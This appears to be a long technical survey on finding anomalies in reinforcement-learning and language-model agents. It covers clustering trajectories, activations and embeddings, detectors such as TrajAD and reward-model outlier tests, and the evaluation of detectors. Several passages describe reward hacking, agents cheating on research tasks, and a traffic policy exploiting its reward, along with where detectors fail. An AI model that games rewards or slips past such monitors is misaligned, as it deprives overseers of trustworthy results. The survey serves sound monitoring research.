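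### The policy behind each episode

How similar two episodes look doesn't reliably show whether the same policy produced them, so Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group episodes by the policy that most plausibly generated them. They published a conference version as Wang, Du and Hu (2026).

Their first method, Policy-Guided K-means (PG-Kmeans), replaces the cluster means of ordinary k-means with $K$ policies. It tries to maximise

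$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_{ij}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t},\theta_j),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if episode $i$ belongs to cluster $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_j$ contains the weights of that cluster's policy. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next don't appear because they are the same for every policy. The method works as follows:

1. Assign the episodes to clusters at random.
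2. For each cluster, train a policy to imitate the actions in its episodes.
3. Move every episode to the cluster whose policy gives its actions the highest total log-probability.
4. Repeat the training and reassignment until no episode moves.

Suppose policy A gives the actions in a three-step episode probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and policy B gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The log-probabilities add up to −0.43 under A and −4.02 under B, so the episode moves to A's cluster.

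Hu and colleagues prove that this process stops. Each reassignment that changes the clusters raises $J$, and retraining cannot lower it, so none of the $K^N$ possible assignments can come up twice. In their experiments, the process stopped within 20 rounds. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy for each cluster, which is not guaranteed with neural networks.

The method can also stop at the wrong clusters. On recordings of Hopper, single runs had an average NMI of 0.26, and only a quarter came close to 1. To deal with this, the researchers ran the method several times and kept the result with the highest $J$. They also started with too many clusters and merged similar ones.

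Their second method, the Centroid-Attracted Autoencoder (CAAE), uses one network for all clusters. An encoder summarises an episode as a vector $z$, and a decoder predicts each action from $z$ and the current state. The main part of its loss for episode $i$ is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t},z_i) \;+\; \alpha\min_j\|\mu_j - z_i\|^2.$$

The first term penalises poor predictions of the actions. The second pulls each episode's vector towards the nearest of several learned centres $\mu_j$. A further term pushes the centres apart, because otherwise they could all collapse to a single point.

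These are the NMI scores for both methods, along with those for a simple baseline that runs k-means on the episodes' returns:

| Data | PG-Kmeans | CAAE | K-means on returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Ant | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Walker2D | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Diagonal | 0.92 | 0.87 | – |
| Takeball | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Pathfollowing | 0.12 | 0.15 | – |
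| Extra | 0.02 | 0.43 | – |

The first four data sets each combine recordings of a moderately good policy and an expert one. On HalfCheetah, the returns alone are almost enough to tell the two apart, so the results on Ant and Walker2D are more impressive. The other four data sets come from small navigation tasks, with three to five policies each and no useful reward.

The failures are especially relevant to anomaly detection. In Pathfollowing, the three policies take different routes but give conflicting actions only near the start, so one network can imitate all of them with little loss. An agent that makes one brief mistake also departs from its normal behaviour for only a few steps of a long episode.

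The correct grouping can also be ambiguous. In an early version of Takeball, four numbered balls were shuffled among four fixed positions, and each expert always collected the ball with its own number. PG-Kmeans nearly always learned four policies that each went to a fixed position instead. These position-based policies explain the recordings equally well and are easier to learn, but they are not the policies the experts followed.

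### Low probability as an anomaly score

A natural next step is to flag an episode if none of the recovered policies makes its actions likely. Hu and colleagues do not test this, but one could define the score as

$$A(\tau) = -\max_j \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t\mid s_t,\theta_j).$$

The three-step episode above scores 0.14. If its actions had probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 under the best policy, it would score 2.07.

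The average can hide a brief mistake. In a 200-step episode where every action has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.105. Lowering one of those probabilities to 0.001 raises the score only to 0.139. The tester should also record the least likely action and its step, to know which part of the episode to inspect.

A more serious problem arises when all the episodes come from one agent. A deterministic policy without memory always takes the same action in a given state, so a single imitating policy can in principle fit every episode perfectly, including the strange ones. A rare response would stand out only if the imitator failed to learn it. This score is better suited to comparing an agent with a trusted reference, for example by fitting the policies to recordings of an earlier version and then scoring a new one. If the tester has the earlier policy, its action probabilities would be more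 accurate than an imitation of them. In either case, the probabilities are unreliable in states far from the reference data, so a low score there is weak evidence that the behaviour is normal.

### Time steps together with what comes next

Yasui and colleagues cluster single time steps to find the repeating phases of a robot's gait. They describe each step by its state and action and the next state and action, put these on a common scale, and use UMAP to reduce them to two dimensions. They then group the steps with Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering that keeps the variance within clusters low.

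Including the actions lets an anomaly detector distinguish a rare response to a common state from the usual response. The current state alone would give both the same description.

To choose the number of clusters, an earlier version of the method looked for the one that made the next cluster most predictable. This favours coarse clusters, since a robot that stays in the same cluster for 99 steps out of 100 is very predictable. The newer version therefore uses a score that penalises staying put,

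$$C_{\text{ext}} = \sum_i w_i\,(1-P_{ii})\max_{j\ne i}P_{ij},$$

where $w_i$ is the share of steps in cluster $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability of moving from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$. A perfect cycle that changes cluster at every step scores 1. The method balances this score against the number of clusters to avoid dividing the gait too finely.

Yasui and colleagues tested both versions on five 1,000-step episodes from each of three robots. The score rose from 0.174 to 0.462 on the four-legged Ant, from 0.775 to 0.846 on HalfCheetah and from 0.007 to 0.023 on Walker2D. Some of the gain comes from optimising the same score that they report. But adding the actions and next state while keeping the old rule for the number of clusters still raised Ant's score to 0.298. The richer description therefore helped too, perhaps partly because the next state makes the next cluster easier to predict.

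Walker2D's score could be low even if its phases are regular, because staying in a phase lowers both factors in the formula. If each phase lasts 6.6 steps on average and always leads to the same next phase, the score is $(1/6.6)^2 \approx 0.023$, about what the researchers measured. To measure how predictable the order of phases is, a tester should first remove the steps where the robot stays in the same cluster.

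When an agent moves through clusters in a reliable cycle, rare transitions are easy to spot. If a robot normally goes through phases 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, a jump from 2 to 4 might be a stumble or an ordinary alternative. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, 2026), the earlier study of HalfCheetah, found a cycle with branches, where the policy may switch its behaviour depending on particular features of the state. It leaves tasks without a regular cycle, which would include Lunar Lander, to future work.

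### Choosing what to cluster

The choice of what to cluster determines which differences between episodes a tester can find.

| What the method clusters | Order of events | Speed | Where it can locate an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state sequences, with DTW | Keeps it | Mostly ignores it | The episode, plus badly matched steps |
| Learned summaries of episodes | Keeps what the encoder learns | Keeps what the encoder learns | The episode |
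| Learned codes | Keeps it | Keeps it, as the time spent in each code | The time step |
| Generating policies (PG-Kmeans) | Ignores it | Ignores it, unless the state includes velocity | The time step |
| Steps with their continuations | Keeps one step ahead | Keeps it over one step | The time step |
| Latent segments, with TRACLUS | Keeps direction within a segment | Ignores it | The segment |

DTW can separate the two lander tilt sequences that single-step scoring could not, (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1). The distance between them is 4, because keeping the values in order forces DTW to match two of the alternating values with values of the opposite sign, and each mismatch adds 2. The PG-Kmeans objective scores each step separately and adds the scores, so shuffling an episode's state–action pairs would not change its cluster.

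Of the methods in the table, only TRACLUS, as Remman and Lekkas used it, uses the policy's internal activations. The others can work with agents whose networks the tester cannot inspect, but they may separate states that the policy treats alike. A tester could combine the approaches by using DTW, which works on any sequence of vectors, to compare latent trajectories, or by using the learned codes to summarise activations instead of states. No published study appears to have compared states and activations as inputs on the same agent with known faults, so it is unclear how much the activations would help.

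## Clustering the runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. Given a task in words, it writes an action, such as a message to a customer or a call to a software tool, reads the reply, and repeats this until it finishes or reaches a limit. Developers often train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, so a tester might want to record, cluster and flag their runs as they would those of a car or a lander.

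A recorded state in Mountain Car is two numbers, while a single recorded step of a language-model agent can be a page of text. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) note in *Divergent Paths* that a run often takes 10 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two runs of the same task can also differ greatly in length, so the twelfth step of one may not correspond to the twelfth step of the other.

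### Vectors from a separate model

Researchers usually turn each step into a vector with an embedding model, a separate network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. This works even when the tester has no access to the agent's internals, and it puts steps from different agents in the same space. It also takes little compute. *Taxi* (2026), which clusters single steps instead of whole runs, can assign steps to clusters by their embeddings or by text patterns without calling a language model.

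An embedding describes the text of a step but captures little of the computation that produced it. In a control policy, two states that lead to very different actions must lie a minimum distance apart in the last hidden layer, but embeddings need not separate steps with very different consequences. An agent that refunds order 1024 instead of order 1042 has made a serious mistake, yet the two commands differ only in the order of two digits, so their embeddings would probably be almost identical.

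The agent's own activations are closer to what Remman and Lekkas clustered, but they are awkward to use. A language model produces a vector at every layer for every token, so the tester has to choose a layer and combine hundreds or thousands of vectors per step. Those vectors also depend on all the text so far, so the same command gives different vectors early and late in a run. *Behavior Graphs* (2026) deals with a milder version of this problem in robots. It takes vectors from the policy's observation encoder. Because the vectors for single time steps are noisy, it averages them over a sliding window, then reduces their dimensions and clusters them.

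*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on language models' activations rather than clustering them. The classifier distinguishes models that exploit flaws in their reward from control models, so training it requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour.

### Runs as paths between clusters

Gill and colleagues cluster the steps of each task separately:

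1. Embed each action and the environment's reply with text-embedding-3-large, an embedding model that produces 3,072 numbers per text, and join the two vectors.
2. Pool the steps from all runs of the task and cluster them with HDBSCAN.
3. Put every step that HDBSCAN leaves out into one extra "outlier" state.
4. Write each run as the sequence of states it visits, which makes it a path through a graph.

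HDBSCAN works like DBSCAN but considers a range of radii and keeps the groups that persist longest. This lets it find tight and loose clusters in the same data, which TRACLUS cannot do. The distance used here is one minus the cosine similarity, and cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the action and reply embeddings both have unit length, the similarity of two joined vectors is the average of the action similarity and the reply similarity. For example, if two steps have the same command and their replies have a similarity of 0.4, their joint similarity is 0.7 and their distance is 0.3.

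Gill and colleagues require each cluster to have at least five steps. An unusual action that appears only four times across all the runs cannot form its own cluster and ends up in the outlier state or inside a larger cluster. A single run that repeats an action five times can form one, much like the hovering lander. The outlier state can also group unrelated steps, and its contents depend on the settings, as TRACLUS's noise segments do. Gill and colleagues treat it as another state in the path and do not use it as an alarm. A tester could start by checking whether runs that enter it fail more often.

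### How well the paths predict success

The experiments used three sets of tasks. In Tau2-Bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecom company. BFCLv3 tests sequences of calls to software functions, and in AgentClinic the agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. Gill and colleagues generated 50 runs per task with each of three existing models, without further training, and kept only tasks where a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

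For each task, the researchers trained a simple classifier on about 33 labelled paths and tested it on the rest. The classifier uses the states a run visits, and can also use pairs or longer sequences of consecutive states. They compared it with a classifier that uses the average of a run's embeddings, and with Precog-RM, a network that learns its own representation from other tasks. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a method scores a successful run higher than a failed one.

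| Tasks | Model | Clusters, states visited | Clusters, with pairs | Averaged embeddings | Precog-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.928 | 0.950 |
| Tau2-Bench | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.930 |
| Tau2-Bench | GPT-5-mini | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| BFCLv3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.857 | 0.854 | 0.830 | 0.876 |
| BFCLv3 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.926 | 0.923 |
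| BFCLv3 | GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| AgentClinic | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.773 | 0.777 |
| AgentClinic | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.792 | 0.782 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| AgentClinic | GPT-5-mini | 0.768 | 0.735 | 0.772 | 0.781 |

Outside AgentClinic, the clusters keep most of the information about success, although they reduce thousands of numbers per step to a single label. The order of the states adds almost nothing on average, with a score of 0.847 for single states and 0.846 for pairs. Pairs help substantially only for GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3. For most of these tasks, a tester could learn nearly as much from which states a run visited as from its full path.

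Precog-RM beat the clusters in eight of the nine rows. It turns a run into one vector and measures that vector's distance from the average successful run and the average failed run of the same task. If those distances are 1 and 2, the predicted chance of success is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-2}) \approx 0.73$. With two labelled runs of each outcome on a new task, it did at least as well as the best simpler method did with eight. But on a kind of task absent from its training, it did no better than an untrained network, so it had not learned what failure looks like in general.

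Gill and colleagues used reinforcement learning only to test whether Precog-RM could save computation. While training another model, Qwen3-8B, on the shop tasks, they stopped each run once Precog-RM predicted its outcome with high confidence, and used that prediction as the reward. One version cut computation by 47.3%, and the trained model passed 31.9% of test tasks, against 35.0% with normal training and 20.8% before training. They call the two trained models' results comparable because the difference is within the variation between repeated trainings, but the average improvement was about a fifth smaller than with normal training.

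The low scores on AgentClinic are harder to explain. Gill and colleagues removed the last step of each run, where the agent states the diagnosis, because it reveals the answer. They argue that the models often reach a diagnosis from their own medical knowledge, so their visible actions hardly matter. When the agents could no longer order tests, there was no confirmed drop in success in 62–83% of the scenarios, depending on the model. However, the table includes only scenarios where success did drop, so this argument cannot fully explain the low scores.

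### Learning from planted errors

Gill and colleagues' classifiers learn what failure looks like for a particular task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, instead trained a language model to read a run and report whether it contains an anomaly and at which step. There is no clustering and no vector for the tester to choose. They define three kinds of anomaly:

- **Task failure:** the agent reasons badly or carries out a wrong action.
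- **Process inefficiency:** the agent completes the task but with loops or detours.
- **Unwarranted continuation:** the agent carries on when the task is impossible or already finished.

To get labelled examples, the researchers took expert runs from an existing collection and introduced an error at one step of each, for example by inserting a wrong tool call. A language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the error had happened. The changed step was labelled as the error's location. The runs did not come from an agent that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The method produced 31,742 anomalous runs, each paired with its original, making 63,484 in total. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with the labelled type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

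Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on these examples. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the best model without this training. The difference was much larger for locating errors, where a model had to name the right step and describe its content at least roughly. The fine-tuned model did this for 53.8% of the runs, and the best model without this training did it for 9.1%. The description matters because models had scored about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing.

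Liu and colleagues also trained the model without any tasks in simulated physical environments, then tested it on those tasks. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as with full training (83.8%), but its score for locating errors fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

A detector could partly learn to spot a change of author rather than the planted errors themselves. In an anomalous run, a language model wrote everything after the error, while the normal runs are entirely original, so the author changes exactly at the labelled step. To test for this, the same language model could rewrite the endings of some normal runs without adding an error. If the detector flags those too, it is responding to style.

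### Outliers in a reward model

Earlier research looked for misbehaviour in the latent space of a reward model. When developers train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, they usually can't ask a person to score every answer, so they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The chatbot may then learn to give answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, such as overly cautious or repetitive ones. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

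Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help to predict preferences. If $X$ is the text, $S$ its latent vector and $Y$ the human preference, training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where $I$ is again the information that two quantities share. The first term rewards information about the preference, and the second penalises other information about the text. Each vector describes a complete answer and comes from the reward model, whereas reinforcement learning changed the chatbot.

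When they plotted the answers, those that GPT-4 judged to be over-optimised mostly lay far from the answers the chatbot had given before reinforcement learning. To measure this, Miao and colleagues proposed the cluster separation index. They cluster the new answers with DBSCAN, find the distance $d_i$ from the centre of each cluster $C_i$ to the nearest old answer, and add up the distances weighted by cluster size:

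$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\,d_i.$$

If all 100 new answers form a cluster whose centre is 0.1 from an old answer, the index is 10. If ten of them instead form a cluster 5 away, the index rises to $90 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 5 = 59$. Because the index measures distance from the older chatbot's answers, it rises when misbehaviour is frequent enough to form its own cluster. But the formula includes only clusters, so taken literally it ignores a single strange answer that DBSCAN leaves as noise.

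In one experiment with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. With InfoRM as the reward model, it stayed much lower. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay and that calculating it requires generating a new set of test answers.

### From the separation index to outlier tests

Several of the same researchers used these outliers as a detector in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), partly because this cost less than asking GPT-4. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, then replaced the clustering with the Mahalanobis distance. They fitted one Gaussian to the old answers, calculated a chi-squared p-value for each new answer, and reported the share below 0.01. They tested this on 15 data sets with four chatbots trained by reinforcement learning.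 The share stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as outliers appeared.

The 0.01 threshold does not reliably give a 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers removed the most distant old answers to make the rest look more Gaussian, which shrinks the estimated variance. In one dimension, removing the outer 5% of a Gaussian would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 2.5%.

Miao and colleagues also subtracted the distance from the reward during training, to keep the chatbot's answers close to its old ones. This lowered the share of outliers, but that is weak evidence of better behaviour because the training penalised the same distance that the test measures. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers, which is better evidence, although GPT-4 had also labelled the hacked answers.

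Other work has since moved away from treating hacking as an outlier. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes CausalRM, which splits a reward model's latent space into a part that should reflect real preferences and a part for confounders such as length. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) groups responses by their gradients, which indicate how training on each response would change the model's weights. A strong language model, used in place of a human expert, then classifies each cluster as hacking or not based on the 16 responses nearest its centre.

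### Unusual conduct, topics and wording

A step can be an outlier because the agent did something odd, but also because the customer asked about something rare or the agent phrased a routine message unusually. Clustering runs from many tasks together makes the latter two causes especially likely. A rarely used model could also look anomalous in a log that mixes models, even when it behaves as it usually does. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analysed runs from a collection of 345,667 and found stable patterns that belonged to the underlying model, even after controlling for the task and the software around the model.

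*Trajectory Guard* (2026) gives direct evidence that general text embeddings are poor at finding anomalies without labels. It averaged the embeddings of each run's steps and looked for outliers, and the F1 score stayed below 0.70. Averaging hides unusual steps, just as averaging action probabilities over a long episode does. Training the embeddings to match runs with their tasks raised the score to about 0.82.

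Yet Gill and colleagues also averaged embeddings and got AUROCs as high as 0.928. The two measures are not directly comparable, but their result was probably better because they compared runs of the same task, which removes most differences in topic, and gave the classifier labels, which identify the differences that matter. Without labels, an outlier detector can score an unusual greeting as highly as a wrong refund.

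Comparing runs of the same task doesn't remove differences in wording. Gill and colleagues also embedded the reasoning that one model wrote before each action on Tau2-Bench. Clusters based on actions and replies scored 0.916, those based on reasoning alone scored 0.790, and those based on all three scored 0.852. Adding the reasoning made hardly any difference without clustering. A plausible explanation is that agents word the same thought in many ways, so the clusters partly reflect phrasing.

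For DeepSeek-V3.2 on Tau2-Bench, clustering only the environment's replies scored 0.955, compared with 0.893 for clustering only the agent's actions. The replies depend on what the agent did, but the customer or a tool could also cause a rare reply, so the tester still has to read the step to find the cause.

The choice of latent space also mattered in the reward-model studies. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a reward model's latent space reliably indicated hacking only after training had removed information unrelated to preferences. Those outliers are unlikely to reflect unusual topics, because the old and new answers were compared on the same data sets. They could still reflect unusual wording, but here the wording can itself be the fault, as with endless repetition.

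Using an agent's own activations would not automatically solve the problem. *Conversational Context Classification* (2026) applies outlier detection to a language model's hidden states to recognise the context of a conversation. If that works, a detector that searches hidden states for anomalous behaviour could just as easily flag a change of subject.

Testers can remove some of this variation before clustering. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) compares software-engineering agents after mapping 184 action patterns from different formats to a common set of categories, so that differences in format are not mistaken for differences in behaviour. *STAPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for training language-model agents, groups steps that start from the same state and flags those with unusual entropy for their group, where entropy measures the agent's uncertainty.

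*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) embedded 98 answers from an agent that decides whether to grant access, and clustered them with k-means. Two clusters held 58 and 37 answers, and the other three held one each, which the analysis treated as negligible. Someone looking for anomalies would start with those three. Each could be an unusual decision or a usual one in unusual words. It's impossible to tell which from the cluster sizes, and sometimes the only way to find out is to read the answers.

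## Testing a detector and finding what it misses

Reading the flagged segments shows how many of the flags were right, but not how many anomalies the detector missed, because nobody reads the thousands of segments it didn't flag. To measure misses, testers need anomalies whose locations they already know, so they usually plant them.

### Planting faults

In Mountain Car, a tester could reverse the agent's pushes for five steps, freeze the velocity reading for ten steps, or swap in a policy with a known defect, such as always taking an unnecessary run-up. A push is reversed after the network computes its activations, so the activations at that step are normal, and a detector that uses only activations can respond only to the states that follow. A frozen reading changes the network's input, so it can change the activations at once. Testing with both faults is useful because a detector that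 finds every frozen reading may still miss most reversed pushes.

The size and kind of a planted fault also affect the result, so testing with only one fault can make a detector look much better or worse than it is. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to the screen in Breakout, their robust detector classified 63.2% of the states correctly, and doubling the noise raised this to 88.5%. Half of the test states were abnormal, so guessing would get 50%. In Asterix, the same detector got 95.0% right when the abnormal states were images from Breakout, but only 46.4% when they were images from Space Invaders.

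With clustering, the number of planted faults matters too, because the planted episodes help determine the clusters. Twenty copies of one fault among 100 normal episodes may form their own cluster. To test for rare faults, a tester should add one faulty episode to the normal ones, cluster them all, check whether the detector flags it, then replace it with another faulty episode and repeat. Running the same test with five, ten and twenty copies of a fault shows how common it can become before the detector stops finding it.

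Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so it helps to test on both. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studies language-model agents that carry out research, does this with a test set called HackBench. The agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and when they did, they used only a few methods. HackBench therefore includes 128 runs with planted cheating. Two language models checked that the planted commands were cheating and that later observations were consistent with them. The test set also includes 41 runs with natural cheating that people had confirmed.

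For control policies, an experiment by He and colleagues suggests a source of natural faults. After fine-tuning, their Mountain Car agent no longer failed from any of the starting states where the original had failed, so running both versions from those states would give matched pairs of failed and successful episodes. The tester should still check how each episode ended, because a new search found about 37 failures in the fine-tuned agent.

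The tester must keep the test faults out of tuning. Tuning and test data should not share episodes, because neighbouring segments of one episode resemble each other, and preferably they should not share kinds of fault either. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) held out entire data sources when they trained language models to detect reward hacking in other models' transcripts. Training improved the average ranking on five of the six held-out sources but not on the sixth, a failure that a random split of all the data could have hidden.

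### Detection rates and the base-rate problem

Four numbers describe most of a detector's performance:

- The **detection rate**, or recall, is the share of anomalies that the detector flags.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of normal segments that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right.
- The **AUROC** is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. It measures how well the scores rank anomalies above normal segments.

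Suppose 1% of 10,000 segments are anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of the anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, so the precision is about 15%. If $\pi$ is the share of anomalies, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

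$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

On a test set where half the segments are anomalous, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. Zhang and colleagues' Atari tests used such a balanced set, so their accuracies are a poor guide to how many alarms would be genuine in normal use. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be genuine when only 1% of segments are anomalous.

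Real anomalies can be rarer still. The median HackBench run has 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands is one. At the rates above, a detector would raise about 13 false alarms in such a run and would have a 90% chance of catching the one cheating command.

A detector with 15% precision may still be useful. The tester reads 585 segments instead of 10,000 and finds 90 of the 100 anomalies, whereas 585 random segments would contain about six anomalies. Whether this is good enough depends on how long it takes to check a segment.

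The AUROC does not depend on the share of anomalies, so a detector can have a high AUROC but low precision when anomalies are rare. The AUROC also includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all normal segments. Testers should therefore also report the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate, such as 1%.

Counting segments can also mislead when one fault covers several of them. Suppose there are ten faults, each covering ten segments. One detector flags every segment of nine faults and misses the tenth fault, while another flags nine segments of each fault. Both detect 90% of the segments, but only the second finds every fault, so the tester should also count the faults with at least one flagged segment.

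### Checking that the clusters are stable

If a cluster disappears when the tester changes a random seed, it is probably not a behaviour mode. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well two clusterings agree. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of items that are in cluster $i$ of the first clustering and cluster $j$ of the second, $a_i$ and $b_j$ the sizes of those clusters, and $n$ the total number of items. Then

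$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\frac12\Big[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\Big]-E}, \qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}.$$

Here $\binom{m}{2} = m(m-1)/2$ is the number of pairs among $m$ items. The first sum counts the pairs that share a cluster in both clusterings, and $E$ is the number expected by chance. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

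For example, suppose one clustering divides six segments into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The first clustering keeps six pairs together, the second keeps seven together, and four pairs are together in both. The number expected by chance is $6 \times 7/15 = 2.8$, so the ARI is $(4-2.8)/(6.5-2.8) \approx 0.32$. The two clusterings treat 10 of the 15 pairs the same way, which is a much higher proportion, but much of that agreement could be chance.

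A tester should repeat the clustering with different PaCMAP seeds and numbers of near pairs, with slightly larger and smaller values of epsilon, and without the embedding. The clusters should agree across seeds, although they may differ between layers for good reasons.

Changing the layer or the embedding also changes where TRACLUS cuts the trajectories, so the segments no longer match. The tester can instead give each time step the label of its segment and compare the labels at each time step.

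The flags can change between runs even when the ARI is high. Suppose two runs on 10,000 segments each find two clusters of 4,950 and flag the remaining 100 segments as noise, but only 20 of the flagged segments are the same. If the other 80 swap places with segments drawn evenly from both clusters, the ARI is still 0.97, although four-fifths of the flags have changed. The flagged sets therefore need a separate comparison, such as the number of segments flagged in both runs divided by the number flagged in either, which here is 20/180, or 0.11.

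Stable clusters can also be wrong. When Mone and colleagues clustered the original Reacher trajectories with their graph method, the ARI with the true groups was 0.00, with no visible variation over five seeds. Clustering their learned embeddings instead raised the ARI to 0.63. This understates the result because the labels leave out the two elbow positions, and splitting each of six equal groups in half, with no other error, gives an ARI of about 0.62.

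The clusters' apparent separation is no substitute for comparing them with the true groups. On Pusher, k-means with six clusters recovered the true groups perfectly from the original trajectories, but the clustering's silhouette score, which measures separation on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.15.

### Comparing the detector with simpler ones

That Pusher result is also a reason to test simple baselines, because clustering the original trajectories was already perfect and learned embeddings could not improve on it. For a latent-space detector, the obvious baseline is the same clustering applied to raw states and actions. If this baseline finds as many of the planted faults, using activations has not improved detection.

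Sorting episodes by return is an even simpler baseline. In Mountain Car the return depends heavily on the starting position, so a fair version would compare each episode with others that started nearby. This baseline finds any behaviour that adds many steps to an episode, so a clustering method is worth the extra work only if it finds behaviour the baseline misses.

Baselines can also show that a test is too easy. For the larger adversarial changes on Enduro, the Euclidean distance got 99.4% right, the same as the Mahalanobis distance. The smaller adversarial changes on Breakout separate the two methods better, with 71.7% for the Euclidean distance and 88.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. A test can also be too hard, as when images from Enduro were the abnormal states in the game Fishing Derby and both methods got 50.0%.

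### When the fault is the usual behaviour

The main objection to finding anomalies by clustering is that a common fault forms a dense cluster and so looks normal. This is especially serious in reinforcement learning, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common. A fault that earns reward, such as parking a car on the ramp to keep the highway moving, will probably become the agent's usual behaviour. The rare faults that clustering can find are more likely to be mistakes that training failed to correct.

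A tester can compare the agent with a trusted policy by running both from the same starting states, clustering all the episodes together, and looking for clusters that contain episodes from only one of them. A cluster that comes only from the tested agent may be a new kind of fault. A cluster that comes only from the trusted policy may show something the agent no longer does, such as merging onto the highway.

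Clustering trajectories from the two policies together requires a common latent space. Separately trained networks may use their units differently, so clustering their activations together would mostly group the trajectories by network. The tester can instead pass the states from both policies through one of the networks. The clustering then needs each policy's actions as a separate input, because the activations reflect only the states.

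Small clusters need care. If the policies behave alike and supply equally many episodes, the chance that all five episodes in a cluster come from the tested agent is 1/32. Among 40 such clusters, one or two would do so by luck. For a cluster with ten episodes, the chance falls to 1/1,024. (This calculation must count episodes, not segments.)

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives some support for this approach from the same kind of traffic task. The policy that exploited its reward usually reached combinations of states and actions very unlikely under the base policy, because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. The paper uses this difference to prevent such exploitation during training, but does not test it as a detector.

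The drawback is that someone has to supply a trusted policy. An earlier version of the agent is easy to get, but any fault it shares with the current version will stay hidden. He and colleagues avoid this problem by training their challenger on the agent's own test runs, but they acknowledge that the comparison relies on the reward function. A challenger that earned less reward because it let the cars merge would never expose the agent that parked on the ramp. The developers could add the missing aim to the reward and repeat the test, but they would first have to know what that aim was.

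### The 2022 benchmark and later results

Pan and colleagues' 2022 comparison with a trusted policy also served as a benchmark, with five combinations of task and faulty reward. Each reward weighted its aims wrongly, measured too little of the situation, or measured the wrong quantity.

Two of their detectors use the Hellinger distance between the probabilities $p_a$ and $q_a$ that the two policies give to each action:

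$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_a \sqrt{p_a q_a}}.$$

It is 0 when the policies agree and 1 when they never choose the same action. If the trusted policy pushes left and right with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the tested one with 0.3 and 0.7, the distance is about 0.37. One detector averages this distance over a run, and another takes its range, the largest value minus the smallest. A third averages a similar measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their AUROCs were:

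| Task and fault in the reward | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, too narrow a scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
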